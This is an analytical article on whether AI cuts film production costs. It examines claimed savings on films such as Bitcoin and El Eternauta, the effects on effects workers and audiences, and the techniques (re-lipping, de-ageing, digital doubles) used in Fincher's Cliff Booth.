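A cinema screen also reveals softness and flicker that viewers may miss on a phone. A 4K cinema frame has about 8.8 million pixels, more than four times as many as a high-definition television frame. Software can enlarge a smaller picture, but it has to invent the extra detail and keep it consistent from frame to frame. Executives interviewed for McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* (January 2026) said that AI output often fell short of the standard for premium productions.

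Repeated attempts still take time. According to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026), Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* alone, with 3,229 AI generations and 242 hours of work. That is about six working weeks, with an average of one generation every four and a half minutes. It is very little time for a film that shows Paris in ruins.

The average cost of a finished AI shot is roughly:

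**C = (g + h) / p + f**

Suppose each attempt at a shot costs $5 in computing and $15 for the artist's time to set it up and check it. If the actors' faces, their movement and the fire each come out right half the time, independently of one another, only one attempt in eight is usable on average, so a usable one costs about $160 to generate. Repairs costing $2,000 bring the total to $2,160, which is 57% less than a conventional version costing $5,000.

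These prices are invented, but they show why human repair can matter more than the price of computing. Free computing would save only $40 on this shot, while halving the repair work would save $1,000. Computing makes up a larger share of the cost when shots are long, need many attempts or have a large picture. McKinsey's January report says that the owners of the best models could also raise prices if rivals fall behind.

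AI-generated effects also raise legal doubts about training data and ownership. Several studios allege that AI companies illegally trained publicly available video generators on the studios' films, according to McKinsey. A studio that makes this complaint in court can't comfortably use the same generator, and an independent producer may have to reassure distributors about using it. American copyright law protects only the human contribution to a work, so others may be free to copy purely generated footage. Training on licensed or specially filmed material, as InterPositive does, reduces the legal risk from training data but does not settle who owns the footage.

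In autumn 2025, Eyeline told TheWrap that it used commercially available video diffusion models and built no custom AI tools. A year later, Фильм Про reported that the company now relied on its own models and avoided ready-made generators from the internet. It also has a rig of 40 cinema cameras for collecting data. This setup may improve control, but a producer with one $60 million film could not afford to copy it.

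### The saving as a share of the budget

If a film spends a share v of its production budget on effects and AI cuts the effects bill by a proportion r, the film saves v × r of its budget. The table applies this formula to the illustrative $60 million film, which has a break-even gross of $140 million, and keeps its other figures unchanged.

| Film | v | r | Saving ($ million) | Break-even gross ($ million) |
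|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few effects, small gains | 8% | 10% | 0.5 | 139.0 |
| Moderate effects | 15% | 40% | 3.6 | 132.8 |
| Heavy effects | 30% | 50% | 9.0 | 122.0 |
| Very heavy effects, executives' hopes met | 50% | 80% | 24.0 | 92.0 |

In the moderate case, v × r is 6%. In the heavy case, it is 15%, and the film can break even on $18 million less in ticket sales. The formula leaves out savings elsewhere in the budget, such as those from reshoots that InterPositive's tools make unnecessary or locations the crew no longer has to visit.

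#### How large is v?

Most estimates of v, the share of a film's budget spent on visual effects, come from big films. In 2023 Shapiro wrote that effects often take 25% of a large budget and sometimes nearly 50%. In about 2020 VFX Voice cited an industry report that put the figure at 20% to 25%.

UK Screen Alliance, the trade association for British effects companies, gave Parliament a lower figure in 2023, saying that effects made up 8.5% of the £4.2 billion of film and television spending that British tax incentives supported. The true share is higher, because the same kinds of production sent £1 billion of effects work abroad over three years. Adding a third of that to both the effects spending and the total gives about 15%. The real average is probably a little lower, since these productions also spent money abroad on other things.

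Real budgets suggest that even 15% may be high for an ordinary film. Follows combined 107 budgets in *How do film budgets change as they grow?* and found that all post-production, including effects, typically took 7% to 9% of budgets above $5 million. Some of those films are old, and some productions may have listed their effects outside post-production. Still, v is probably well below 15% for most dramas and comedies, though it could reach 30% for an effects-heavy science-fiction film.

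A film can have many effects shots without spending a lot on them. The war film *All Quiet on the Western Front* had about 500 on a $20 million budget, according to VFX Voice, and earned an Oscar nomination for its effects. If effects took 15% of that budget, each shot cost an average of about $6,000.

#### How large is r?

Estimates of r vary much more widely. Studio executives expect efficiency gains of up to 80% or 90% in visual effects and 3D modelling, according to McKinsey's 2025 article. In McKinsey's January 2026 report, however, industry leaders said they were finding potential gains of 5% to 10% in specific uses, much of it from work before filming. The value of r could well lie between these ranges, since the higher one reflects what executives hope for in effects and the lower one comes from early trials across production.

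Nikola Todorovic, whose company makes the AI effects tool Flow Studio, claims a 95% cut in production costs in *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie* (Dean, 2026). He has a product to sell, and the claim can't apply to a normal film with well-paid actors. Industry veterans told *Fortune* (Lake, 2025) that AI could make production more efficient but couldn't solve its main cost pressures. Eyeline says that conventional effects would have cost about ten times as much for one sequence of the series *El Eternauta*, which implies a 90% saving on that sequence. But one sequence may suit the tools far better than the rest of a production.

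An estimate for a whole film has to average the savings on easy and hard work. Suppose tracking, roto and removal make up 30% of an effects bill and AI cuts their cost by 70%, backgrounds make up 25% and their cost falls by half, and the cost of everything else falls by 10%. The total saving, r, is then 21% + 12.5% + 4.5%, or 38%. These shares are guesses, but they show that r can reach about 40% only if AI does very well at the routine tasks and those tasks are a large part of the bill.

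Labour costs provide another check on r. Shapiro estimates that labour makes up 50% to 60% of post-production spending. At 60%, a production would have to cut two-thirds of its labour hours to reach an r of 40% through labour alone, and five-sixths to reach 50%. Cheaper rendering and smaller offices would also save some money, so 40% is plausible but optimistic for a whole film. The 50% in the heavy case is less plausible, since films with the most effects also tend to have more of the fire, water and creatures that AI handles least well.

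The consultancy Bain estimates that AI and other technology could cut the cost of a blockbuster by 15% to 20%, according to TheWrap's *AI Can Shave Millions From Film Production Costs Without Replacing Creatives*. That estimate covers the entire production, whereas the heavy case saves 15% from effects alone. Bain also describes a science-fiction film whose budget fell by more than 40%, but credits the savings to replanning with virtual production techniques, which use digital sets during planning and filming.

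#### What the producer keeps

An effects company that finishes the work in half the time may not halve its price. But Roland Berger expects competition to put the most pressure on medium-sized effects companies, because they earn much of their income from the routine tasks that AI speeds up. That should push prices down. McKinsey expects most of the value from faster production to go to distributors, the large studios and services that buy films. An independent producer may therefore find that a buyer offers less for the finished film.

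Tax credits shrink the saving further. UK Screen Alliance says places such as Canada, France and Australia refund 35% to 50% of effects spending. If a producer was going to get back 35%, cutting the bill by $3.6 million saves the producer only $2.3 million. On the same figures, the break-even gross falls by $4.7 million instead of $7.2 million.

Film-makers may also spend the savings rather than cut their budgets. A studio executive told McKinsey in 2025 that when effects become cheaper, "the movie doesn't get cheaper—it looks better". Alec Wrubel, a McKinsey consultant, gives *Star Wars* as an example in the firm's *Lights, camera, algorithm*. The first film cost about $60 million in today's money, and *The Rise of Skywalker*, made four decades later with better computers, cost about $600 million. A mid-budget producer with a fixed sum to spend has less freedom to do this.

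The ambitious film that has to come down from $120 million to $90 million must cut its budget by 25%. If effects make up half the budget, AI would have to halve the effects bill to save that much. If they make up 30%, AI would have to cut the bill by 83%, which is close to what studio executives hope for but far beyond the gains they reported in January.

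## What films and series made with AI have saved

Doug Liman's *Bitcoin*, a thriller with AI-generated locations, sets and lighting, is the film most relevant to Pitt's claim. Its reported budget is $70 million, and its producer says it would have cost more than $300 million to make conventionally. The table compares it with four other productions.

| Production | Reported cost | What AI made or changed | Saving claimed | Commercial result |
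|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bitcoin*, film, unreleased at the start of September 2026 | $70 million | Locations, sets and lighting | More than $230 million | No US distributor in May 2026 |
| *El Eternauta*, series, 2025 | Undisclosed | A collapsing building | About 90% on one sequence | Streaming only |
| *Here*, film, 2024 | About $50 million | Younger faces for the lead actors | – | About $16 million in ticket sales |
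| *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, film, 2026 | About $1.5 million | All the images and voices | – | About $270,000 in ticket sales |
| *Freedom*, 20-minute short | About £30,000 | Settings and effects | About 94% | Three awards |

Everyone who claims a saving here either made the AI images or has a stake in the company that did. The claims may be true, but they all rest on estimates of what the work would have cost without AI.

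### Where the $300 million comes from

Ryan Kavanaugh, the producer of *Bitcoin*, told reporters visiting the London set in March 2026 that his team had estimated the cost of filming in real places at more than $300 million, according to TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie*. The film's story has about 200 locations, from Antarctica to Antigua, and Kavanaugh called a version shot on location "obviously unproducible".

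The A.V. Club instead gives the conventional cost as $230 million. That is exactly the difference between $300 million and $70 million, so someone probably mistook the claimed saving for a budget.

The cast worked for 20 days in a former car showroom lined with grey screens. Builders made only simple stand-ins, such as stairs and platforms, and overhead lamps lit the room evenly. Production designer Oliver Scholl designed the sets in the usual way, with drawings and 3D models, and his team then gave those pictures to the AI as a guide. The cinematographer lit the scenes inside the AI program.

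Much of the saving would therefore come from filming rather than visual effects. The production avoided travel, did not build and scrap full sets, and needed its actors for only three weeks. Gal Gadot, one of the stars, said she spent far less time than usual waiting for the crew to set up lights and described filming "on and on and on for 10 hours", according to The A.V. Club's *Gal Gadot would be "out of the game completely"* (2026). Savings like these come on top of any cut in the effects bill, and they could matter to a drama with many locations but few conventional effects.

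No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* calls the $300 million claim "probably impossible to verify" without the script or an independent budget. It points out that only huge superhero films and *Avatar* sequels cost that much, and asks whether the figure is marketing. Kavanaugh has a reason to advertise a large saving because he co-founded Acme AI & FX, which produced the film and has ten more projects planned. Liman's AI company, 30 Ninjas, also worked on the film.

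The bigger problem is that nobody would have made the $300 million version. Without AI, the producers would have cut most of the locations or abandoned the film. At a Google event in May, Liman said the film uses 150 cities, while a traditional feature on a comparable scale might use 40 locations, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). He also refused when his line producer, who manages the budget, asked him to reduce the cast to 70.

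Suppose $40 million of the $300 million would have gone on costs that don't depend on the number of locations, such as the script and the stars. The other $260 million comes to $1.3 million for each of the 200 locations. A version with 40 locations would then cost $92 million, and AI would have saved $22 million, or 24%. The $40 million is a guess, but the example shows how much of the claimed saving may come from counting locations that no one would have paid to visit. At $92 million, even the conventional film would be almost within Pitt's range.

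### What has happened to the film since

When Liman and Kavanaugh committed to the film about two and a half years ago, Liman thought post-production would take 40 years, but they hoped the technology would improve. By early 2026 the estimate was three years, and in May he put it at six months, crediting advances in Google's models. He was speaking at Google's own event, but his estimate is close to the 30 weeks TheWrap had reported in April.

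Liman showed ten minutes of the film at Cannes in May and said the response was strong. The film still had no US distributor on 22 May, according to World of Reel, a film news site. At the end of August, *Gal Gadot Defends Starring in AI Movie With Casey Affleck* (Loving, 2026) still described it as upcoming and gave the same $70 million budget. Gadot said around then that she hadn't seen a single shot. The producers had announced that budget before most of the AI work was done, so the final cost could be higher.

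*Bitcoin* gives Pitt some support, since it shows that someone will pay $70 million for a film made this way. But according to Wikipedia's *Bitcoin (film)*, much of the money came from Calvin Ayre, the gambling and cryptocurrency businessman whom Pete Davidson plays in it. If so, his decision is weak evidence of what a studio would approve. *Bitcoin* would have to sell $160 million of tickets to break even, using the marketing costs, other income and ticket share from the earlier illustrative film.

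### A cheaper film or a bigger one

People who claim savings often confuse making a mid-budget film a little cheaper with bringing a more expensive film into Pitt's range. The producers of *Bitcoin* claim to have cut the cost of a $300 million film to $70 million, although PPC Land says using 150 locations "was not a cost-reduction exercise" and calls it a creative expansion.

Netflix's Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta* has the same ambiguity. It used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with conventional tools. He added that using those tools would have cost too much for the series' budget. Eyeline's tenfold figure for the cost may be an independent estimate. But time and cost rarely fall by exactly the same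 proportion, so one figure may be a loose retelling of the other.

If Netflix could not have made the sequence conventionally within the series' budget, it did not save 90% of the sequence's price. For example, if the conventional sequence would have cost $1 million and the AI version cost $100,000, Netflix spent $100,000 on something it would otherwise have left out or made smaller. The series looked more expensive, but its budget didn't fall. This is still useful to a producer, since a backer may prefer a $60 million film that looks as if it cost $90 million. AI would then help a film get made by raising its expected income rather than lowering its cost.

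Amazon's biblical series *House of David* also used AI to add scale. Its first season had about 70 AI-generated shots, and its second had more than 350. The increase suggests that the producers found the tools worthwhile, but the shot counts don't measure savings. Some of the 350 shots probably replaced conventional effects, while others may have been added only because they were cheap to make.

Robert Zemeckis's *Here* (2024) is an older example from within Pitt's budget range. Tom Hanks and Robin Wright play a couple from their teens to old age, and AI made them look younger. The film cost about $50 million and sold only about $16 million of tickets worldwide. On the illustrative figures, it would have lost about $2 million even if the production had cost nothing. The real marketing costs may have been lower, but the other income very likely was too. AI may have helped the producers make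 the film they wanted, but no saving in production would have made up for the low ticket sales.

### Whether the savings are real

The A.V. Club complains that the savings have yet to appear. Its main example is *Bitcoin*, which still cost $70 million although Liman shot it in what the article calls "a grey void". The A.V. Club also questions how much a production can save by having a computer redo something until it is perfect when an artist could simply make it, and cites Nvidia executives as agreeing that a person can be cheaper than heavy use of AI.

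The *Bitcoin* example is weaker than it sounds, because a film can cost $70 million and still be much cheaper than it would have been without AI, particularly with several well-known actors to pay. The point about repeated attempts is better, because the time an artist spends on failed versions and repairs can use up the saving. But the article gives no figures from a film, and the remark about Nvidia concerns the price of AI in general. The A.V. Club is right that the evidence is poor, but that is a reason to doubt the size of the savings, not to conclude that there are none.

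Thomas Righini Carrington (2026), the producer who defended Pitt's economics in *Broadcast*, says his company made *Freedom*, a 20-minute experimental short that combines real actors with AI-generated settings and effects, for around £30,000. He estimates that a comparable result by traditional methods could easily have cost £500,000 or more, which would put the saving at about 94%. He also says almost every finalist at his AI Movie Awards, held in London in November, used AI to do something its budget would not otherwise have allowed.

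He knows what *Freedom* cost, so the £30,000 figure is probably reliable. The £500,000 figure is harder to assess, because he gives no breakdown and someone with £30,000 to make a short film could not have spent that much. As with *Bitcoin*, the realistic alternative to using AI was a more modest film. Finalists at an AI film award are also a selected group, because a production that tried the tools, found them too slow and went back to conventional effects would have no AI film to enter.

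*Freedom* cost £1,500 a minute. At that rate, a two-hour film would cost £180,000. Even at the estimated cost of making *Freedom* conventionally, a film of that length would cost only £3 million. Films in Pitt's range spend much of their money on stars, experienced crews and large-scale filming, and AI can't cut those costs by 94% without changing the kind of film being made.

Righini Carrington concedes part of this. He says that costs move, mainly to "human talent and AI generation itself", and that the saving depends on people who already know how to make a film. He would spend a £500,000 budget on better actors, directors and writers, and use AI to reduce the cost of sets, travel, extras and crews. By his account, the film would still cost £500,000, but the money would buy more. This is closer to the case of *El Eternauta* than to that of a producer trying to reduce a budget.

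A more convincing test would start with two bids for the same script, one conventional and one using AI, for a film the producer could afford to make either way. The producer would then compare the bids with what the finished film actually cost, including repairs and failed attempts. Studios may well do this privately, but they have little reason to publish the results, because suppliers would learn how much the studios are willing to pay.

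### What the savings mean for effects workers

Large savings on effects normally come from spending fewer hours on each shot. The effect on jobs depends on how many more shots film-makers order. If AI cuts the hours on an average shot by 40%, an effects company needs two-thirds more shots to keep the same number of people busy. *House of David* had about five times as many AI shots in its second season as in its first, but one growing series can't represent the whole industry.

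*Bitcoin* employed 107 cast members, 100 people on the shoot and 54 other crew, according to TheWrap, and 55 AI artists were to work on it in post-production. TheWrap describes the crew as fairly normal for an independent film, while a blockbuster can employ thousands. So the production eliminated thousands of jobs if the alternative was the $300 million film, but far fewer if the alternative was a film with 40 locations. The producers can't reasonably claim the whole $230 million saving and also say the lost jobs would never have existed.

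The kinds of work also changed. Some lighting jobs were not needed, and building sets for 200 locations was never feasible. The A.V. Club summarized Gadot as saying in an interview that AI only replaced workers such as set and lighting crews. Her own words were that AI handled "sets and the lighting" and that "a lot of people" worked on the film. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a production may employ many people but none of the electricians a conventional version would have needed.

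Liman argues that AI film-making creates jobs. PPC Land reports that 30 Ninjas has hired leading film editors who were out of work, and that screenwriters are generating shots for *Bitcoin*. These are real jobs in a shrunken industry, but a new company nearly always adds staff as it grows, and its hiring doesn't show how many people its customers stop employing. Liman also said that Hollywood now makes a quarter as many large-budget films as it once did. The six largest studios' wide releases fell by only 39% between 2019 and 2024, so he was either exaggerating or thinking of a longer period or a narrower group of films.

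The fall in production makes it hard to measure what AI has done to effects jobs so far. The largest recent loss came in February 2025, when the Technicolor group, which owned the effects company MPC, collapsed. Its chief executive blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, a costly separation from its former parent company, and a drop in orders after the writers' strike. The collapse had little to do with generative AI, but it affected thousands of artists, who then had to look for work just as the tools were improving. A company that now hires half as many people for rotoscoping may also never appear in any count of redundancies.

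New artists could suffer first, because AI is best at rotoscoping and clean-up, the tasks on which many people start their careers. If the industry stops paying beginners to do this work, it will need another way to train the experienced artists who repair AI shots. This is a problem for producers as well as job-seekers, because Righini Carrington says experienced people must direct the technology.

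### What audiences have paid for

The clearest commercial failure is *Sanxingdui: Future Past* (also translated as *Future Memories*), a Chinese science-fiction film in which AI generated all the actors, voices and settings. Regulators licensed it for cinemas in April 2026 (Caixin, *Bona Film Wins Approval for China's First AI Movie in Theaters*, 2026), and it opened on 23 October with more than 10,000 screenings scheduled for the first day. It took an estimated $180,000 in its first four days (Ganglani, *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*, 2026) and about 1.8 million yuan, or $270,000, in its first three weeks (TechSpot, *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office*, 2026).

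Bona Film Group, the producer, says the film cost more than 10 million yuan, or $1.5 million. Ticket sales came to only 18% of that, before cinemas took their share. The true cost may be higher. TechSpot puts it at tens of millions of yuan. The New Indian Express' *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026) reports Bona's statement that nearly 100 people worked on the film over more than two years. Split among them, $1.5 million would be about $15,000 each for the whole period, with nothing left for computing, so either most of them worked on it briefly or the figure leaves out some wages.

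AI did not make *Sanxingdui* especially quick to produce, either. It took at least two years, although its makers started when the tools were much worse. CGTN's *China's first fully AI-generated animated film hits the big screen* (2025) reports that another film, *The Reunion Journey*, took one year instead of the usual three to five.

The weak Chinese film market, where ticket revenue fell 30% over the first ten months of 2026, can't explain *Sanxingdui*'s small audience. *Niu Lai*, a crudely animated film about a newborn calf, took more than 30 million yuan the same year, about 17 times as much as *Sanxingdui*. According to Dao Insights' *Niu Lai*, it earned around $1,000 in its first week, before online ridicule, cheap tickets and communal screenings made it a hit. It is probably the $200 animated film that *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026)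 contrasts with *Sanxingdui*. Viewers were evidently willing to pay for bad animation when they found it funny and could enjoy it together.

Chinese audiences also watch a lot of AI-generated video when it is short and free or very cheap. Ganglani reports that more than 95% of the roughly 120,000 microdramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, compared with almost none a year earlier. Microdramas are very short serials made for phones, and some cost as little as $3,000 to make. On the video platform Douyin, AI-generated short dramas had more than 200 billion views in September. Michael Berry, a University of California professor quoted by TechSpot, suggests that people may see AI video as cheap entertainment for a phone and expect something better when they pay to go to a cinema.

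Quality seems to matter more to some viewers than the use of AI. Iris Yang, who saw *Sanxingdui* at a free preview, told the news agency AFP that she would not have bought a ticket, but would pay for an AI film that matched *Avatar*. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, also doubts that people will go to the cinema for AI-generated films unless they reach that standard, though he thinks they might do better on streaming services. No AI film of that standard exists yet, and people don't always behave as they predict.

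*Sanxingdui* is also a poor test of Pitt's proposal, which was to use AI as a tool in films with human actors and larger budgets. Ben Affleck's *Animals*, which Netflix released on 9 October, is closer to that description. Affleck said he used AI "for lots of things" in the film but was hesitant to identify them because a film should preserve the illusion of reality. The film's reception would be hard to interpret, because Netflix sells no tickets for home viewing and viewers who don't know which shots used AI can hardly react to them.

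Some viewers noticed the use of AI in *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* and objected to it. Tomasso, the critic who listed the film's visual faults on the social network X, also wrote that "blatant and egregious" AI use had overshadowed what could have been a great sequel, and Landymore reports that others agreed. A few posts can't show what most of the audience thought, and people who dislike AI are more likely to look for its mistakes. But if enough paying viewers react as Tomasso did, lost ticket sales could outweigh the $6 million a production saves on effects. On the illustrative figures, a $12 million fall in ticket sales would cancel that saving.

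## How AI alters or copies an actor's performance

Pitt told *Esquire* that a copied performance "might not be my choices". Three months later, David Fincher explained how he had used AI on Pitt and his co-stars in *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*. They were describing very different techniques. A film-maker can use AI to move a strand of hair without changing anything the actor did, or to generate an actor who was never on set.

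### Retouching hair and eyes

Artists can use AI software to retouch small faults in finished footage, such as a wig that sits stiffly in the wind or an actor who looks slightly to one side of the person they are talking to. The artist marks the area with a matte, and the software generates a replacement that fits the neighbouring frames. To correct an eyeline, the software has to turn both eyeballs by the same small angle and redraw the eyelids, which move with them.

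Fincher gave the example of using AI to make a wig move like real hair while an actor drives with the wind in their face. Lopez (2026), in *David Fincher and the Cliff Booth AI Snafu*, reports that he has also acknowledged using it to fix eyelines. Landymore reports that Fincher had already used generative AI to tidy the composition of shots in the restored version of *Se7en*.

When AI alters an actor's performance, the usual faults are strands of hair that merge or shimmer and eyes that lose the small reflections that make them look wet. The altered shot keeps nearly all of the acting, but where an actor looks is part of the acting. If Pitt glances away from a co-star half a second early, whoever corrects the glance has to guess whether he meant it.

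### Matching one take's face to another's voice

*Re-lipping* changes an actor's mouth in filmed footage to match different recorded dialogue. Often the actor rerecords the line in a studio while watching the shot, which film-makers call looping or automated dialogue replacement (ADR). The new dialogue can also come from another take of the same scene, which is the use Fincher described on the podcast *The Big Picture*.

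In *David Fincher Is All In On A.I. In Filmmaking* (Franklin, 2026), Fincher says he combines the take that looks best with the sound that works best, even if they don't match. If the film can't cut to something else during the mismatch, he says, "we could use A.I. to re-lip that thing".

Suppose Pitt says "I told you to wait in the car", and his face is better in take 7 but his voice is better in take 12. The line lasts 1.8 seconds in take 7 and 2.1 seconds in take 12. To combine them, the software needs both takes and usually some other footage of Pitt talking, so that it gets his teeth and lips right. It tracks his head through take 7, divides the sound from take 12 into very short pieces, and predicts a mouth shape for each frame. Then it masks the lower part of his face and generates new lips, jaw and cheeks that fit both the predicted shapes and his unaltered eyes. An artist blends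 the edges and restores the grain.

Lips have to close completely for *m*, *b* and *p*, sometimes for only two or three frames, and a re-lipped mouth may not quite shut. Teeth can blur, and a hand passing in front of the mouth can spoil the tracking. A subtler problem is that Pitt's eyes and brows still follow the timing of take 7, so with the seven extra frames he may finish the thought, and blink, before his voice reaches "car".

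Nobody has said how many lines in *Cliff Booth* went through this process. Fincher estimated the film's ADR at "maybe five percent" and said it took four or five days. Franklin takes this to mean that AI kept re-recording to a minimum. The Express Tribune's *David Fincher addresses AI backlash over Brad Pitt’s new Cliff Booth film* (2026) treats those days as part of the work of combining takes. Фильм Про reports that AI handled the rest of the synchronisation. That doesn't mean 95% of the dialogue, because most lines in a film keep the sound recorded with the picture and need no synchronising.

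### Changing an actor's age

De-ageing keeps the actor's movement and timing but replaces the surface of the face. One common method trains a network on recent pictures of the actor and pictures of the actor when young. An *encoder* compresses each face into a short list of numbers, and two *decoders* learn to turn these lists back into pictures, one of the older face and one of the younger. Because both decoders use the same encoder, the list comes to describe what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as expression, head angle and lighting. To de-age a shot, an artist runs the new footage through the encoder and then through the decoder for the younger face.

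AI de-aging works badly if the old pictures don't include the right angle or light. Skin often looks waxy, and a frown can look weaker on a smooth forehead because wrinkles help to show expression as well as age. Pitt turns 63 in December 2026, and a younger face won't change how he moves, for example when he gets out of a chair.

Strange reports that Fincher scanned his actors' bodies for *Cliff Booth* so he could move them around the film more freely, and that the scans helped him de-age them for some flashbacks. Strange doesn't quote Fincher on the de-ageing or describe the steps. The scans suggest that at least part of the work used 3D models rather than the purely picture-based method above.

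#### The digital head in *Benjamin Button*

Fincher had already changed Pitt's apparent age in *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008), in which Pitt plays a man who is born old and grows younger. For most of the first hour, an aged version of Pitt's face appears on the body of a much smaller actor. The effects company Digital Domain built the whole face as a 3D model and used Pitt's acting to animate it.

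Sculptors used a cast of Pitt's head to make busts of him in his sixties, seventies and eighties, which the team scanned. In a separate session, Pitt made a long series of facial expressions while cameras measured how his skin moved. The team broke the expressions down into basic muscle movements, such as raising the inner end of an eyebrow, and transferred each movement to the old heads.

On set, smaller actors in blue hoods played Benjamin's body. Later, Pitt watched the edited scenes and performed the face and voice in front of several cameras. Digital Domain turned that performance into instructions for the digital head, then attached the head to the filmed body, lit it to match the set, and added hair and eyes.

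A simplified version of the calculation is:

**F(t) = N + w₁(t) · D₁ + w₂(t) · D₂ + …**

F(t) is the position of every point on the face at time t, and N is the old head at rest. Each D is the change in those positions when one muscle movement, such as a complete smile, is at full strength. Each w runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of that movement appears. If w is 0.3 for the smile and 0.8 for the raised eyebrow, the old man smiles slightly with his eyebrow well up.

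The sculptors and modellers supplied N, and Pitt supplied the timing and strength of each w. So the facial acting was his, although the image was not. But animators also corrected the values of w by hand, and could have given Benjamin a bigger smile than Pitt's by raising the smile's w from 0.3 to 0.5.

That bears on Fincher's main defence of *Cliff Booth*. He says "there are no sliders that allow me to change performance" and calls behaviour "sacred". He also says the process on *Benjamin Button* was much harder and "much more opaque", and that people who hate AI should have found those older techniques a moral transgression. He has a point, because the weights on the digital head were effectively sliders and gave film-makers more direct control over an expression than re-lipping does. *Benjamin Button* won an Oscar for its visual effects.

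The comparison addresses only the objection to changing a performance. It doesn't address the objection in Lambie (2026), *AI is the least of Cliff Booth’s problems*, that the technology rests on "pilfering other people's work", or some viewers' opinion that the shots looked bad.

### Placing an absent actor in a scene

Fincher told the *Telegraph* that his lead actors, whom Strange identifies as Pitt and Scott Caan, were unavailable for a beach sequence. The crew filmed the background without them. Fincher says the team then used a surface scan of the actors, captured their gait, and added them to the shot behind the lens flares.

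A surface scan records only the shape and colour of a person's skin and clothes, so artists add a virtual skeleton whose joints bend the surface as they move. The recorded gait supplies the angles of the hips, knees and shoulders at each moment. Artists then add the figures to the shot like any other digital element. A generative model can help at this stage by making the cloth, hair and light in a rough version of the figures look more natural.

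In the quoted account, Fincher doesn't specify what AI did in the beach scene. Effects companies made digital doubles from scans and recorded movement long before generative AI, so much of the scene may be conventional work, though Strange and Lopez both treat it as AI.

Digital walkers tend to slide because a stride recorded on a hard floor doesn't push into sand, and their clothes may hang too stiffly. Distance and glare hide much of this, which is probably one reason the technique suited that shot.

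Strange disliked the decision and would have preferred a body double filmed from behind. A double would at least have been a real person on a real beach, and would have earned a day's pay. But by Pitt's own argument, the digital version keeps more of him if the gait really is his, because the audience sees his walk instead of a double's. Neither version includes anything Pitt might have done in response to the place, the weather or Caan.

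### Generating the whole performance

Ruairi Robinson's February 2026 video shows Pitt fighting Tom Cruise on a rooftop for about 15 seconds, though neither actor took part. Robinson wrote that he had given a two-line prompt to Seedance 2.0, a new video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

Hollywood responded within days. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works on a huge scale without permission and told it to stop. Disney and Paramount sent legal demands. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, sided with the studios and objected to the use of its members' faces and voices. The New York Times (2026) was covering the video by 16 February. Around that time, ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards.

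The studios own films and characters, and their complaint is about what ByteDance used to train the model and what the model can reproduce. The union was defending actors' interest in their own faces, which Cruise and Pitt have regardless of who owns the films.

A model of this kind can reproduce Pitt's likeness without a body scan. Its training examples probably included many pictures and clips of him, some with his name in the caption, so it can connect the name in a prompt with his face. Typical faults are faces that gradually stop resembling the real person, blows that seem to have no force, and limbs that pass through each other.

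A short fight suits the method because it has little dialogue and the fast movement gives viewers little time to study a face. The clip lasts 15 seconds. A two-hour film would need about 480 clips of that length, and across them both men would have to stay recognisable and their feelings would have to develop from scene to scene.

The prompt was also only two lines long, which is enough to specify who is fighting and where, and perhaps how the shot should look. It didn't determine which man was tired or whether one hesitated before hitting the other. The model filled in those details from patterns it learned in training. Pitt didn't choose them, and Robinson didn't choose most of them either, except by deciding that the clip was good enough to post.

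### What Fincher confirmed and what viewers inferred

Complaints about *Cliff Booth* began on 19 November, during early screenings and before Fincher had confirmed any particular use of AI. The next day, The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* noted that the film credits a "generative consultant". The credit is good evidence that the production used generative AI, but it doesn't show which shots used it. Landymore and The A.V. Club also cite a Bloomberg report from March that links Fincher and a forthcoming film starring Pitt to InterPositive's AI tools.

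| Date in 2026 | Who | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Fincher, in the *Los Angeles Times* | AI exists, so why not use it? | General defence that names no shots |
| From 19 November | The critic Patrick Tomasso | Faces change, physics looks wrong, and AI made signs, fire and traffic | Inferred from a screening |
| 25 November | Fincher, on *The Big Picture* | He joined sound and picture from different takes, with re-lipping where necessary | Confirmed |
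| By 28 November | Fincher, in the *Telegraph* | AI can make a wig move like real hair | Confirmed as a use he favours |
| By 30 November | Fincher | The team added absent lead actors to a beach scene | Confirmed, though the part AI played is unclear |
| 30 November | Lambie | AI made a character's fall onto a horse | Inferred from the film |
| 4 December | Strange | Scans helped to de-age actors in flashbacks | Reported without a direct quotation |

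Fincher recorded the podcast before critics saw the film, although it came out after the complaints, according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans*, so his remarks about re-lipping weren't a reply to Tomasso. He did volunteer that a few shots were still imperfect and expected to be able to fix them, Фильм Про reports. He came closer to replying in the *Telegraph* interview, which The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema”* (2026) covered on 28 November. He said he didn't understand why people were so upset and declined to discuss whether AI was hurting cinema. By 30 November he was calling the argument a "culture war" that had nothing to do with movies, according to Lambie.

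Fincher and his critics could both be right about the changing faces. Re-lipping generates a new lower face in every frame where it is used. If the new jaw is slightly too narrow, or the join moves, the actor briefly looks like someone else, even though nobody meant to alter the acting. De-ageing can fail in the same way.

The complaints about physics are harder to reconcile with his defence. Lambie describes a brief shot in which Caan's character falls backwards off a roof towards a horse and somehow turns in mid-air to land in a riding position. Viewers of the trailer also noticed two people on a wagon who seem to hold the reins of horses behind them. Fincher has not explained either shot in the interviews that reporters quote. If AI did generate the fall, it didn't change how any actor read a line, but it replaced a stunt performer's work in a film about a stuntman. That would mean "behaviour"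 is sacred only when the performer is a leading actor.

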